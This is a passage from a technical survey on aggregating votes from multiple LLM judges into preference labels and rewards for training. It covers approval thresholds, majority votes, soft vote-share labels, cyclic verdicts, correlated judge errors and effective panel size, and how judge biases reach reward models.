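Requiring four approvals instead of three removes few corrupted pairs but half of the sound ones. Doubling the panel while requiring the same proportion of approvals removes nearly all the remaining corrupted pairs and loses almost no sound ones, but only if the new verifiers don't repeat the old ones' mistakes. That is a strong assumption, since the three grammar judges often made the same mistakes.

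The experiments used DPO to train Qwen2-7B on the approved pairs. The trained models refused fewer harmless requests and were less affected by noisy labels. Stricter thresholds reduced factual coverage and worsened calibration on some datasets. This is consistent with the loss of sound pairs shown in the table and with the lower scores in the Donkey experiment after a third and fourth judge were added.

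Specialised verifiers add another problem, because the others can outvote the one best suited to catch a particular error. Suppose a response contains a factual error that the factuality verifier catches 90% of the time, while each of the other three verifiers approves the pair 90% of the time. The pair passes a 3-of-4 rule 75% of the time, usually because the other three all approve it, but passes a 4-of-4 rule only 7% of the time. A developer who wants to keep more data than unanimity allows could give the factuality verifier a veto and require only two approvals from the other three.

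## Majority votes and vote counts as training signals

So far the judges' votes have decided which pairs enter the training set and which response counts as better. A developer can also train on the votes themselves, by turning them into a reward or by recording in each label how the judges split. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of combining five small judges into a reward, and none of these methods produced as good a policy as a single judge did.

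### One small judge against five

In this experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model both answers questions and writes rubrics, each a short list of weighted criteria for marking the answers to one question. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters marks each answer against the rubric from 0 to 1, rather than labelling pairs. Training switches between the two tasks every 50 steps, and the judge stays the same throughout. While the model learns to answer, its reward is the judge's mark.

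To reward the model for writing good rubrics, Li and colleagues pair a current answer with one the model wrote 20 to 100 training steps earlier. They treat the newer answer as better because the model should have improved in between. A rubric earns a high reward if the judge using it scores the newer answer well above the older one. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained model's rubric had five equally weighted criteria, including a correct method and a correct calculation. The trained model's rubric put 80% of the weight on the answer being 144, which even a very small judge model can check.

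The panel runs replaced the single judge with five judges from four model families, each with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The table shows how accurately the rubrics ranked responses on two benchmarks when the 1.7-billion-parameter judge applied them, and the final policy's average score across 12 tests.

| Reward | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 46.0% | 44.4% | 69.3% |
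| Majority voting | 42.7% | 43.8% | 66.2% |
| Score averaging | 37.9% | 29.4% | 67.3% |
| Agreement-based reward | 45.7% | 50.4% | 67.7% |
| Average margin and format | 46.2% | 49.3% | 66.4% |
| Average margin, agreement and format | 45.1% | 45.7% | 66.2% |

Majority voting tied for the worst policy. Score averaging led to a better policy but by far the worst rubrics. The agreement-based reward had the best policy of the five combinations and the best rubrics on JudgeBench. Its formula is

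R = v − (1 − κ),

where v is the share of judges that mark the newer answer higher and κ is Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts chance, limited here to values from 0 to 1.

For a single pair, this kappa equals −0.25 whenever the five votes are split, whether 4–1 or 3–2, and the limit raises it to 0. If Li and colleagues compute kappa for each pair separately, as their formula suggests, and set it to 1 when all five judges agree, then a 5–0 vote for the newer answer gets a reward of 1, a 4–1 vote gets −0.2 and a 3–2 vote gets −0.4. Only a unanimous vote for the newer answer gets a positive reward, so the most successful combination would be close to the unanimous rule. A 0–5 vote would get 0, so a rubric that misleads all five judges would score higher than one that misleads only one.

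### Does calibration explain the result?

If the five judges had been equally accurate and made independent mistakes, their majority should have been more reliable than a single judge, as the purity figures for the majority rule showed. Li and colleagues suspect that the judges were calibrated differently, so that the same mark meant different things from different judges, and that combining their marks weakened the signal.

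Majority voting is a good test of this because calibration can't affect it. A generous judge and a harsh one cast the same vote as long as both score the newer answer higher. Yet majority voting produced a worse policy than score averaging did.

The rubric scores don't fit the explanation well either. For any pair, the average of the five margins equals the difference between the two average marks, so the "average margin" reward also mixes differently calibrated judges. Yet that reward produced the most accurate rubrics on RewardBench 2, while score averaging produced the least accurate. The reward for correct formatting may explain this difference. With a single judge, adding the formatting reward raised rubric accuracy from 37.2% to 46.0%, and this gain is almost the same as the gap between the two panel runs.

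A majority vote also gives less information than a vote margin, since votes of 3–2 and 5–0 earn the same reward. But a yes-or-no reward did no harm with a single judge, where the policy scored 69.5%.

The simplest explanation is that the single judge's 69.3% was partly luck. Li and colleagues also trained policies with single judges of six sizes, and the scores ranged from 66.5% to 69.3% with no clear relation to judge size. The lowest score came from the 4-billion-parameter judge, the largest member of the panel. The policy trained with a 0.6-billion-parameter judge, which is too small to apply rubrics reliably, scored 67.9%, higher than any policy trained with a panel. The six single-judge runs average 67.9% and the five panel runs 66.8%, so the panels' disadvantage is closer to one point than to three.

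Nearly all of the gap between the single judge and majority voting also comes from four unstable tests: two programming tests, a reasoning test and a chat test. On the other eight tests, the two policies score the same on average. On one of the programming tests, policies trained with different single judges scored between 72% and 86%.

A panel might still produce rubrics that work with other judges. Li and colleagues report that the rubrics from all the panels transferred better than those from the single judge, but their figures support this only for the agreement-based reward. With two larger judges, the rubrics trained on that reward beat the single judge's in three of four comparisons. On JudgeBench, for example, they scored 46.2% against 40.2% with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge. The rubrics trained on average margin and format lost all four comparisons.

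### A majority over answers

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results with majority votes, but its voters solve problems instead of judging responses. Three copies of a small language model answer the same question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. The most common final answer becomes the consensus, with a random choice if all three differ. Responses that end in the consensus answer form the positive set G⁺, and the rest form the negative set G⁻. The preference pairs match every response in G⁺ with every response in G⁻.

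A 2–1 split among the copies yields two preference pairs and a unanimous answer yields none, so DPO trains only on questions on which the copies disagreed. The unanimous rule, by contrast, discards disputed items. Some of the DPO labels must be poor, because on 46% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, no two copies of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed before training, and the consensus answer to those was picked at random.

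Even so, the labels were useful. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered correctly on its own after different kinds of training on the consensus.

| Training | MATH | GSM8K | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 57.9% | 29.7% |
| Imitating the majority's responses | 23.2% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding the majority answer | 29.7% | 62.5% | 33.1% |
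| KTO, which uses positives and negatives without pairing them | 39.4% | 72.4% | 38.4% |
| DPO on the preference pairs | 46.0% | 77.4% | 51.2% |

Part of the gain comes from shorter responses. Samanta and colleagues cut responses off at 256 tokens, and training taught the models to reach an answer within that limit. But the improvement persisted when they removed the limit.

Consensus labels were also nearly as good as labels from the answer key. When the copies debated after reinforcement learning with consensus labels, their final majority was right on 44.8% of MATH problems, compared with 48.6% after training with the answer key. On GSM8K, consensus labels led to 84.2% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the answer key.

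It is less clear whether the debate itself improves the labels. Across four models and two datasets, DPO on the consensus after debate raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 points, compared with 5.7 for DPO on the majority of the first, independent answers. But the training prompts for DPO on the consensus also included the other copies' reasoning, so the two methods differed in both labels and prompts. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) found that debate changed the accuracy of majority answers by 0.4 points on one dataset and not at all on another.

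Majority voting has an advantage when applied to answers rather than judges' choices, because wrong answers to a mathematics problem can all be different. A judge comparing two responses can be wrong in only one way, so mistaken judges always agree with one another. Suppose three solvers are each right on 40% of problems and their wrong answers never coincide. Two or more then give the same answer on 35% of problems, and that answer is always right. If three judges are each right on 40% of pairs, their majority is wrong on 65%. The advantage is smaller in practice because copies of one model repeat the same wrong answers.

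The method also works only when a program can match the answers, which rules out essays or personal advice. It labels a response by its last line, so a response with faulty reasoning becomes a positive example if it happens to reach the consensus answer. A judge that reads the whole response might have rejected it.

### What a 2–1 label leaves out

With either kind of majority, the reward model sees only which response won. Suppose a share p of the judges prefers y_w to y_l, and let d be the score gap r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l). If every judge's verdict counts as a separate training example, the average Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is

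−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

The slope of this loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p, which is zero when σ(d) = p. The best score gap is therefore

d = log(p/(1 − p)).

A 3–2 vote gives a gap of 0.41, a 2–1 vote gives 0.69 and a 4–1 vote gives 1.39. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, prove the same result and note that a unanimous vote has no finite optimal gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

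A majority label replaces the vote share p with 1. A 2–1 pair then has the same loss function as a 3–0 pair, and training pushes the two scores in each pair further apart however large the gap already is. Training on the vote share would stop widening a 2–1 pair's gap at 0.69, but at that gap the majority label still pushes the scores apart with a third of the maximum strength. In practice the gap stays finite because training ends and similar pairs with the opposite label push the other way.

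Those similar pairs determine how strongly the reward model learns a preference that the judges share. In the earlier example of three grammar judges who each prefer rewrites 70% of the time, a reward model trained on their individual votes would score a rewrite 0.85 above an equally good minimal correction. Majority labels would raise that gap to 1.29 and unanimous labels to 2.54. Vote shares would keep it at 0.85, which preserves the judges' bias without amplifying it.

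### Vote shares as labels

To use vote shares, the developer stores p with each pair and trains on the loss above. This requires no new software, because entering a 2–1 pair three times, twice with the majority's choice as the preferred answer and once with the order reversed, gives the same average loss. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) calls such shares soft preference labels. Replacing d with the difference between DPO's implicit scores gives the loss used in conservative DPO.

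A single judge can supply soft labels too. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists three ways to get them: asking the judge repeatedly and averaging its choices, asking it to state a degree of preference, or using its answer probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did. All three measure how unsure one judge is, so a judge that always prefers the longer response will appear certain, and only comparison with a different judge could reveal the bias.

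Soft labels can keep a policy from moving far enough toward high-reward responses. If p is 0.5, conservative DPO pulls the two implicit scores together, even though a tie is no reason to change the policy. In a small simulation with 100 possible actions, *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* found that the soft-label loss reproduced the preferences accurately but left the policy's most likely action in a low-reward region, where the training data had a peak. With hard labels, the policy moved to high-reward actions. A developer with a separate reward model can partly offset this effect of soft labels by lowering the drift penalty β.

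The same work proposes a compromise that keeps the ordinary DPO loss but multiplies the score difference d by 2p − 1. A 3–0 pair keeps its full weight, a 2–1 pair gets a factor of one third, and a tie has no effect. When training starts and d is zero, a 2–1 pair produces the same gradient as it does under the soft-label loss. Later, the soft-label loss stops increasing d once it reaches 0.69, while the compromise keeps increasing it, though more gently than a hard label would. In tests with labels from Google's PaLM 2, the compromise produced better responses than hard labels, and its advantage was greatest on data where most labels had only moderate confidence. Conservative DPO did poorly on that data.

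### Few votes and correlated votes

Three judges can produce only four vote shares. If 70% of all suitable judges would prefer y_w, a panel of three splits 2–1 in its favour 44% of the time and 1–2 against it 19% of the time. In the remaining 37% of cases the panel is unanimous, so the soft label is the same as the hard label from a majority vote. Reducing the typical error in p to 0.1 would take 21 independent judges.

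Much of this noise cancels out over a large dataset, because the loss is linear in p and the errors raise the share as much as they lower it on average. Halpern, Micha and colleagues prove something similar for squared error in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*: having only n annotators per pair raises every model's expected error by the same constant, so the best model stays the best. But a large reward model can memorise individual pairs, and then a 3–0 vote that occurred by chance produces an extreme gap for that pair. Adding an imaginary vote to each side limits this gap. A 3–0 vote becomes 4–1, with a gap of 1.39, and a 2–1 vote becomes 3–2, with a gap of 0.41.

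Errors that the judges share don't cancel out over a large dataset, and they make a lopsided vote look like stronger evidence than it is. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests how severe this can be. After adding one imaginary vote to each side, an 8–1 result from nine independent judges justifies a gap of 1.50. If the nine judges provide only as much information as two independent ones, the same result justifies a gap of about 0.82.

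A soft label also doesn't show why the judges split. A gap of 0.69 may mean that every judge found the choice close, or that one judge has different tastes from the other two. Halpern and colleagues therefore train several reward models, so that the share of models preferring a response matches the share of annotators who prefer it. This takes a modest number of models, which grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error a developer will accept. A developer who wants a single policy still has to decide how to combine the models.

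### Contradictory verdicts

Counting votes pair by pair can produce labels that contradict one another. Suppose one judge ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can satisfy all three labels. If these were the only training pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss would be lowest when all three scores are equal.

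A single judge's choices can also form cycles. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, had leading models compare every pair among four candidates and found cycles in 5.0% (GPT-5.2) to 8.2% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of cases. Choosing at random, without ties, would produce a cycle 62.5% of the time.

To remove cycles, Liu and colleagues treat the verdicts as a graph, with an arrow from the better response to the worse one in each pair. They then look for the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles. Suppose the verdicts are A over B, A over C, B over C, B over D, C over D and D over A. Counting wins ties A with B, and C with D. But every cycle passes through the arrow from D to A, so removing that arrow alone leaves the order A, B, C, D. Each response's reward is then its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, here 2, 1, −1 and −2. Finding the smallest set is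 slow for large graphs, so they use a fast approximation.

They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with these rewards, using one 32-billion-parameter judge, and ran each method five times.

| Treatment of the verdicts | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 ± 0.5 |
| Share of comparisons won, cycles left in | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Random way of breaking cycles | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Reversing the conflicting arrows | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
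| HodgeRank, a least-squares ranking method | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Removing the conflicting arrows | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

Removing conflicting arrows scored 1.3 points higher than leaving them in, a difference of about two standard errors. In a further test, removal scored higher with all four judge prompts, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The advantage is probably real but small, and HodgeRank did almost as well. Reversing the arrows did worse than removing them, which is consistent with Yeh and Li's experiments, where removal usually beat flipping.

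A small effect is unsurprising, because without a cycle the method removes nothing and the rewards rank the responses in the same order as their win rates. With four candidates and this judge, cycles appeared in 6.7% of cases, though they become more common in larger groups.

Liu and colleagues assume that cycles come from random mistakes. That is plausible for one judge asked about one quality, but not for the three judges with different rankings at the start of this discussion. None of their arrows is a mistake, so removing one makes an arbitrary choice among three responses that deserve equal scores. The method also does nothing about consistent bias, since a judge that always prefers the longer response, for example, never produces a cycle.

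### Losses that act as voting rules

With a panel of judges, the developer can label each arrow with its number of votes and look for the ranking that overrides the fewest votes. This is the Kemeny rule from voting theory. The Bradley-Terry loss on vote shares behaves more like the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point each time a judge ranks a rival below it.

Majority labels and vote shares can rank responses differently. Suppose three judges rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 3–2, so the Kemeny order is A, B, C, and hard majority labels give the same order. But B has 7 Borda points to A's 6, because no judge ranks B last. A reward model fitted to the vote shares on all three pairs scores B about 0.3 above A, although most of the judges prefer A to B.

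The fitted scores also depend on which pairs the developer includes. Without the pair of B and C, minimizing the same loss gives A a score 0.41 higher than B's. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that when no set of scores can reproduce the preferences exactly, the best Bradley-Terry reward depends on how responses are sampled.

An and colleagues designed losses that follow other voting rules. Their loss for the Kemeny rule is σ(−d/τ), where d is the preferred response's lead and τ is a small positive number. It is close to 1 when a pair is in the wrong order and close to 0 when the order is right, so the total approximates the number of overridden votes. Another loss imitates the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals a candidate beats, regardless of margin. Both would favour A in the example. An and colleagues tested these losses only on synthetic preferences,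 so it is not yet known whether they train a better reward model on real judges' votes.

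## How far agreement among judges can be trusted

Another vote adds evidence only if the judges make their mistakes on different items, but every rule for combining judges treats it as more evidence regardless. The three grammar judges often made mistakes on the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli measured how much evidence a larger panel loses when its judges' mistakes overlap.

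The nine judges, from seven developers, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets. Two of the datasets test natural language inference, in which a judge decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The third asks which of two explanations is better. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when its answer differed from the most common human label.

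### The effective number of votes

Give each judge a list with a 1 for every item it got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right. The average correlation between two judges' lists, φ, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same items. For k judges, the effective number of votes is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows, for judges that give scores, that the formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of k independent errors has variance σ²/k. If the errors are correlated, the variance is σ²[1/k + φ(k − 1)/k], and the second term doesn't shrink towards zero as the developer adds judges. This variance equals σ²/n_eff.

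On the main dataset, MNLI, the correlation φ between judges was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. By the same formula, three judges are worth 1.68 and five are worth 1.95. No number of judges with this correlation can be worth more than 1/0.391 = 2.56.

Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, where each item is a prompt with a better and a worse response. The last column below gives the accuracy that a majority vote would have if the judges kept their individual error rates but erred independently.

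| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single judge | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three datasets. A developer who can't tell which judge is best still gains from the panel, since the average judge was right on only about 67.5% of the MNLI items. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result when fifteen models answered multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

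Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would be if the judges erred independently. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them, while independent judges would have been right on nearly 100%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one in the thousand for independent judges with the same error rates. The figures imply that the judges split between two wrong answers on 22 of the 51, which can't happen when judges compare two responses.

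### Is the human majority a fair standard?

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. Of the 51 items, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer. Doubtful reference labels also inflate the correlation, as they may have done for the grammar judges. Afrin and Shihab prove that the same holds for scores, where noise in the reference cannot be distinguished from an error that all the judges share.

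This explains only part of the result. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers, gave the lowest value. Rewording the prompt, reversing the label order and making the judges' output more random barely changed the MNLI figure, but asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three inference datasets. The estimate favors people because Kohli draws labels at random from the hundred given to each item, which leaves out any tendency of particular annotators to make mistakes on the same items.

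### Weighting judges by reliability

A majority vote counts a weak judge as much as a strong one. The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, estimates each judge's reliability without knowing the correct labels. It can start from the majority's labels and count how often each judge matches them. It then gives more weight to judges that match more often, recomputes the labels, and repeats these steps until the labels stop changing.

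The method assumes that judges err independently once the true answer is fixed. When they don't, it can favor the less accurate judges. Suppose two judges are near-copies that always agree and are right 70% of the time, while a third is independent and right 90% of the time. The copies win every majority vote, so the starting labels always match their choices. The third judge matches those labels only 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the time. The method then treats the copies as fully reliable, although using the third judge alone would have produced much more accurate labels.

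In the nine-judge study, Dawid–Skene lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. That gain was the best result from any stable method, but it closed only 11% of the gap to independent judges. Weighting judges by their accuracy against human labels added at most 0.2 points. Weights based on the measured correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI.

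*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models how the judges' votes depend on one another instead of assuming they are independent. It attributes this dependence to overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts. Such a model could give less weight to the two near-copies in the example.

No method that uses only the judges' scores can detect an error that all of them share, as Afrin and Shihab prove. Suppose every judge gives long answers one point too many. Their scores would be identical to those of unbiased judges if long answers really were one point better, so the level of disagreement would be the same too. Only an outside check, such as a human label or a program that tests the answer, can tell the two cases apart.

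Judges that often disagree can still share errors. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to compare responses that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. The models agreed only modestly, with an average Cohen's kappa of about 0.4. When the advertisement had no "sponsored" label, people liked it best late in the response but before the end, while seven of the eight judges preferred it at the very end. The judges' majority vote also predicted people's choices less accurately than an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on human comparisons.

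### What shared votes do to each label

The purity figures for the three rules apply to independent judges. To show how shared errors change them, this example uses the same three judges, who each accept 70% of good responses and 20% of bad ones, and assumes that half of all responses are good. With probability 0.4, all three cast the same vote, as if one judge had voted three times; otherwise they vote independently. The correlation between any two judges' votes on responses of the same quality is then 0.4, close to the value on MNLI.

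All three judges now reject a good response with probability 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3³ = 13.6%, compared with 2.7% before. They all reject a bad one with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.8³ = 62.7%. Bad responses therefore make up 62.7/(62.7 + 13.6), or 82%, of those that all three judges reject.

| Label | Purity with independent votes | Purity with shared votes |
|---|---|---|
| Any-judge positives | 67% | 70% |
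| Any-judge and unanimous negatives | 95% | 82% |
| Majority positives | 88% | 84% |
| Majority negatives | 81% | 77% |
| Unanimous positives | 98% | 85% |

Under the any-judge rule, shared errors make only the negatives less accurate, raising the proportion of wrong labels among them from 5% to 18%. The positives become slightly more accurate, because a single judge less often accepts a bad response that the others reject. Under the unanimous rule, shared errors make both the positives and the negatives less accurate.

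If the qualities of the two responses are independent, the share of any-judge pairs that rank a bad response above a good one also rises, from 1.7% to 5.4%. Under the majority rule, this share rises only from 2.3% to 3.6%, so the any-judge rule now reverses a larger share of its pairs. Pairs of two bad responses fall from 32% to 25% of the any-judge data but are still its most common fault.

A larger panel made the any-judge negatives almost perfectly pure when the judges were independent, but in this model it lowers their purity, from 82% with three judges to 76% with ten, approaching the single judge's 73% as the panel grows. When ten judges vote independently, at least one usually accepts a bad response, which removes it from the negatives. Most of the remaining negatives are therefore responses on which all ten cast one shared vote.

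That decline depends on how the sharing arises. Suppose instead that some responses are harder to judge than others, so that each has its own probability of acceptance. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) uses a model of this kind, in which the probabilities follow a beta distribution. With the same correlation of 0.4, the any-judge negatives are 84% pure with three judges and 93% pure with ten. So with ten judges, the same average correlation and n_eff can mean that either 7% or 24% of the negatives are wrong.

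Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. Chen also gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The count is small, and any mistakes in the answer key would look like shared failures. The models were also solving problems rather than judging responses.

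A developer who uses the any-judge rule should therefore have people check a random sample of the responses that every judge rejected, to measure the purity of the negatives. If the true purity is near 82%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes about 230 checks.

### New model families or new prompts

A developer can enlarge a panel by adding models or by giving the existing models different prompts. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues tried both at Amazon in *SynthAVE* (2026). Their judges read a product description and decided whether a stated attribute, such as the colour of a laptop stand, was correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. Seven models from different developers, each with three prompts, made 21 judges, which labelled 12,726 products in four languages.

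The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.36, so the 21 judges were equivalent to 21/(1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6, independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between two prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models. Groups of three judges were right on 91.8% of products on average when they used three models with one prompt each, compared with 89.9% when they used one model with three prompts.

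Going from one prompt to three still added about two points, whether the panel had one model or all seven. Nine judges built from three models averaged 93.7%, slightly more than the 93.2% from seven different models with one prompt each. A developer who has run out of suitable models can therefore gain a little from a second or third prompt.

Kohli found a much smaller benefit from mixing developers. The average correlation was 0.44 between two models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. However, Scarinci and colleagues' "same family" pairs were one model with two prompts, while Kohli's were two separate models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Kohli's most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) likewise reports that confident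 errors recurred across providers more often than chance would predict.

Lower correlation may not prevent many shared errors anyway. If two judges accept bad responses at rates f₁ and f₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, they both accept the same bad response with probability

f₁f₂ + ρ√[f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂)].

With both rates at 0.2 and a correlation of 0.36, the result is 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%, while lowering both rates to 0.15 and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%. A developer might therefore gain more by replacing a lenient judge with a stricter one than with an equally lenient one from another company.

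Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to study pairs drawn from 15 open models. They trained simple classifiers to predict from each model's internal activity whether a claim was true. When the two models came from different families, the error correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

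### Unanimous juries checked by running the code

Human labels can be doubtful, but a program can check whether a database query is correct. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda had six open models each write one query for each of 82 tasks, for a total of 492 queries. They ran every query on ten databases and counted it as correct only if its results matched those of a human-written query on all ten. The same six models then served as judges in all 63 possible unanimous juries of one to six members.

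The best juries of two or three judges still accepted nearly all the correct queries, but they also accepted just under 60% of the wrong ones, compared with more than 60% for the most lenient single judges. If three judges each accepted 60% of the wrong queries independently, all three would accept only 22% of them. The gap suggests that the judges tended to accept the same wrong queries, although a jury of one stricter judge and otherwise very lenient ones would produce a similar figure.

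Nearly all juries of four or five judges accepted few incorrect queries, but they also rejected more correct ones than smaller juries did. Shared votes weaken both effects. In the three-judge model above, they raise the proportion of good responses that pass unanimously from 34% to 49%, and the proportion of bad ones from 0.8% to 8.5%.

For preference pairs, one judge rejecting a correct response does less harm than all the judges accepting an incorrect one, because the rejection only removes the correct response from the data.

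The choice of judges mattered as well as their number. Juries that included OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were often among the best of their size, while those with weaker models tended to rank near the bottom. The false-acceptance rates are probably imprecise, because five of the six models wrote correct queries for almost every task. Most of the wrong queries must have come from the sixth, CodeLlama 34B. CodeLlama could hardly tell its own correct queries from its wrong ones when it acted as a judge.

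### When a unanimous verdict is reliable

In SynthAVE, the panel did better than its low number of effective votes might suggest. It was right on 95.2% of products, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. However, experts reviewed only the 11% of products where the panel contradicted the label assigned during data generation, and the panel's answers on the rest were automatically counted as right.

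An audit of 400 of those other products implies that about 2% of all the original labels are wrong and match the panel's choice. Correcting these labels would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93%. If the best single judge was right in half of these cases, its accuracy would stay at 92.1%, and the panel's lead would shrink from three points to one.

The audit also included 100 products on which all 21 judges agreed with the original label, and the annotator found no errors among them. A true error rate of 3% would produce that result only about 5% of the time, so these unanimous labels were clearly better than the ones on MNLI, where 9% were wrong. The task was more objective, and the original label provided a check on each verdict that didn't depend on the judges. A developer who knows how a response was made, for example because someone deliberately inserted an error, can use that knowledge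 as the same kind of check.

Reliability varies just as widely when models solve problems themselves. Liu found that when four models agreed on an answer, it was right 99.5% of the time on the MATH-500 mathematics problems, 76.9% on GPQA (graduate-level science) and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro (ten-option questions in many subjects). In Liu's model, the probability that M models all give the same wrong answer is

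s^M × E[(1 − p)^M],

where p is a model's chance of being right on a given problem and s is the chance that a wrong model picks the most tempting wrong answer. The second factor is the probability that all M models are wrong. In open-ended mathematics, s can be small, but for judges comparing two responses it is always 1.

A developer can catch some of these mistakes without correct labels by looking for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues showed models two opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models each accept both claims, they share at least one error. When judges compare responses, a developer can show them each pair in both orders. If one response is better than the other, two judges that choose whichever response comes first must both be wrong in one of the two orders.

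This test misses judges that consistently prefer the worse response, so a panel that never contradicts itself may still share many errors. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted, depending on the dataset.

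## Which judge biases reach the reward model

A judge's bias changes a candidate's label only when the other judges' votes leave the result open. Suppose three independent judges each accept a bad response with probability 0.2, except that judge 3 accepts bad responses from its own model family with probability 0.6. Under the any-judge rule, judge 3 decides the label whenever the other two reject the response, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Under the majority rule, it decides only when the other two split (32%), and under the unanimous rule only when both accept (4%). For a bad response from judge 3's own family, the 0.4 increase in its acceptance probability therefore raises the chance of a positive label by 26 percentage points under the any-judge rule, 13 under the majority rule and 1.6 under the unanimous rule.

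The table shows how often a bad response from the favoured family becomes a positive, depending on how many judges have the bias.

| Rule | No judge biased | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-judge | 49% | 74% | 87% | 94% |
| Majority | 10% | 23% | 46% | 65% |
| Unanimous | 0.8% | 2.4% | 7.2% | 22% |

Under the any-judge rule, the first biased judge causes more than half of the increase in the reward model's bias. Under the majority rule, most of the bias reaches the reward model once two judges share it. Under the unanimous rule, most of the increase comes when a third judge shares the bias.

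Stricter rules make the absolute effect smaller but the ratio larger. One biased judge multiplies the chance of a positive label by 1.5 under the any-judge rule, 2.2 under the majority rule and 3 under the unanimous rule. If all three judges are biased, the unanimous rule multiplies it by 27. The ratio matters because the Bradley-Terry loss depends on how often one kind of response beats another. Take one bad response from judge 3's family and one from elsewhere, with only judge 3 biased:

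| Rule | Chance of a training pair | Family's response wins | Best score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-judge | 51% | 75% | 1.1 |
| Majority | 29% | 72% | 1.0 |
| Unanimous | 1.4% | 86% | 1.8 |

The unanimous rule's pairs are the most lopsided, but there are very few of them. Most of the family's bad responses that remain in the rule's training data lose to good responses, which limits what the reward model can learn from the lopsided pairs.

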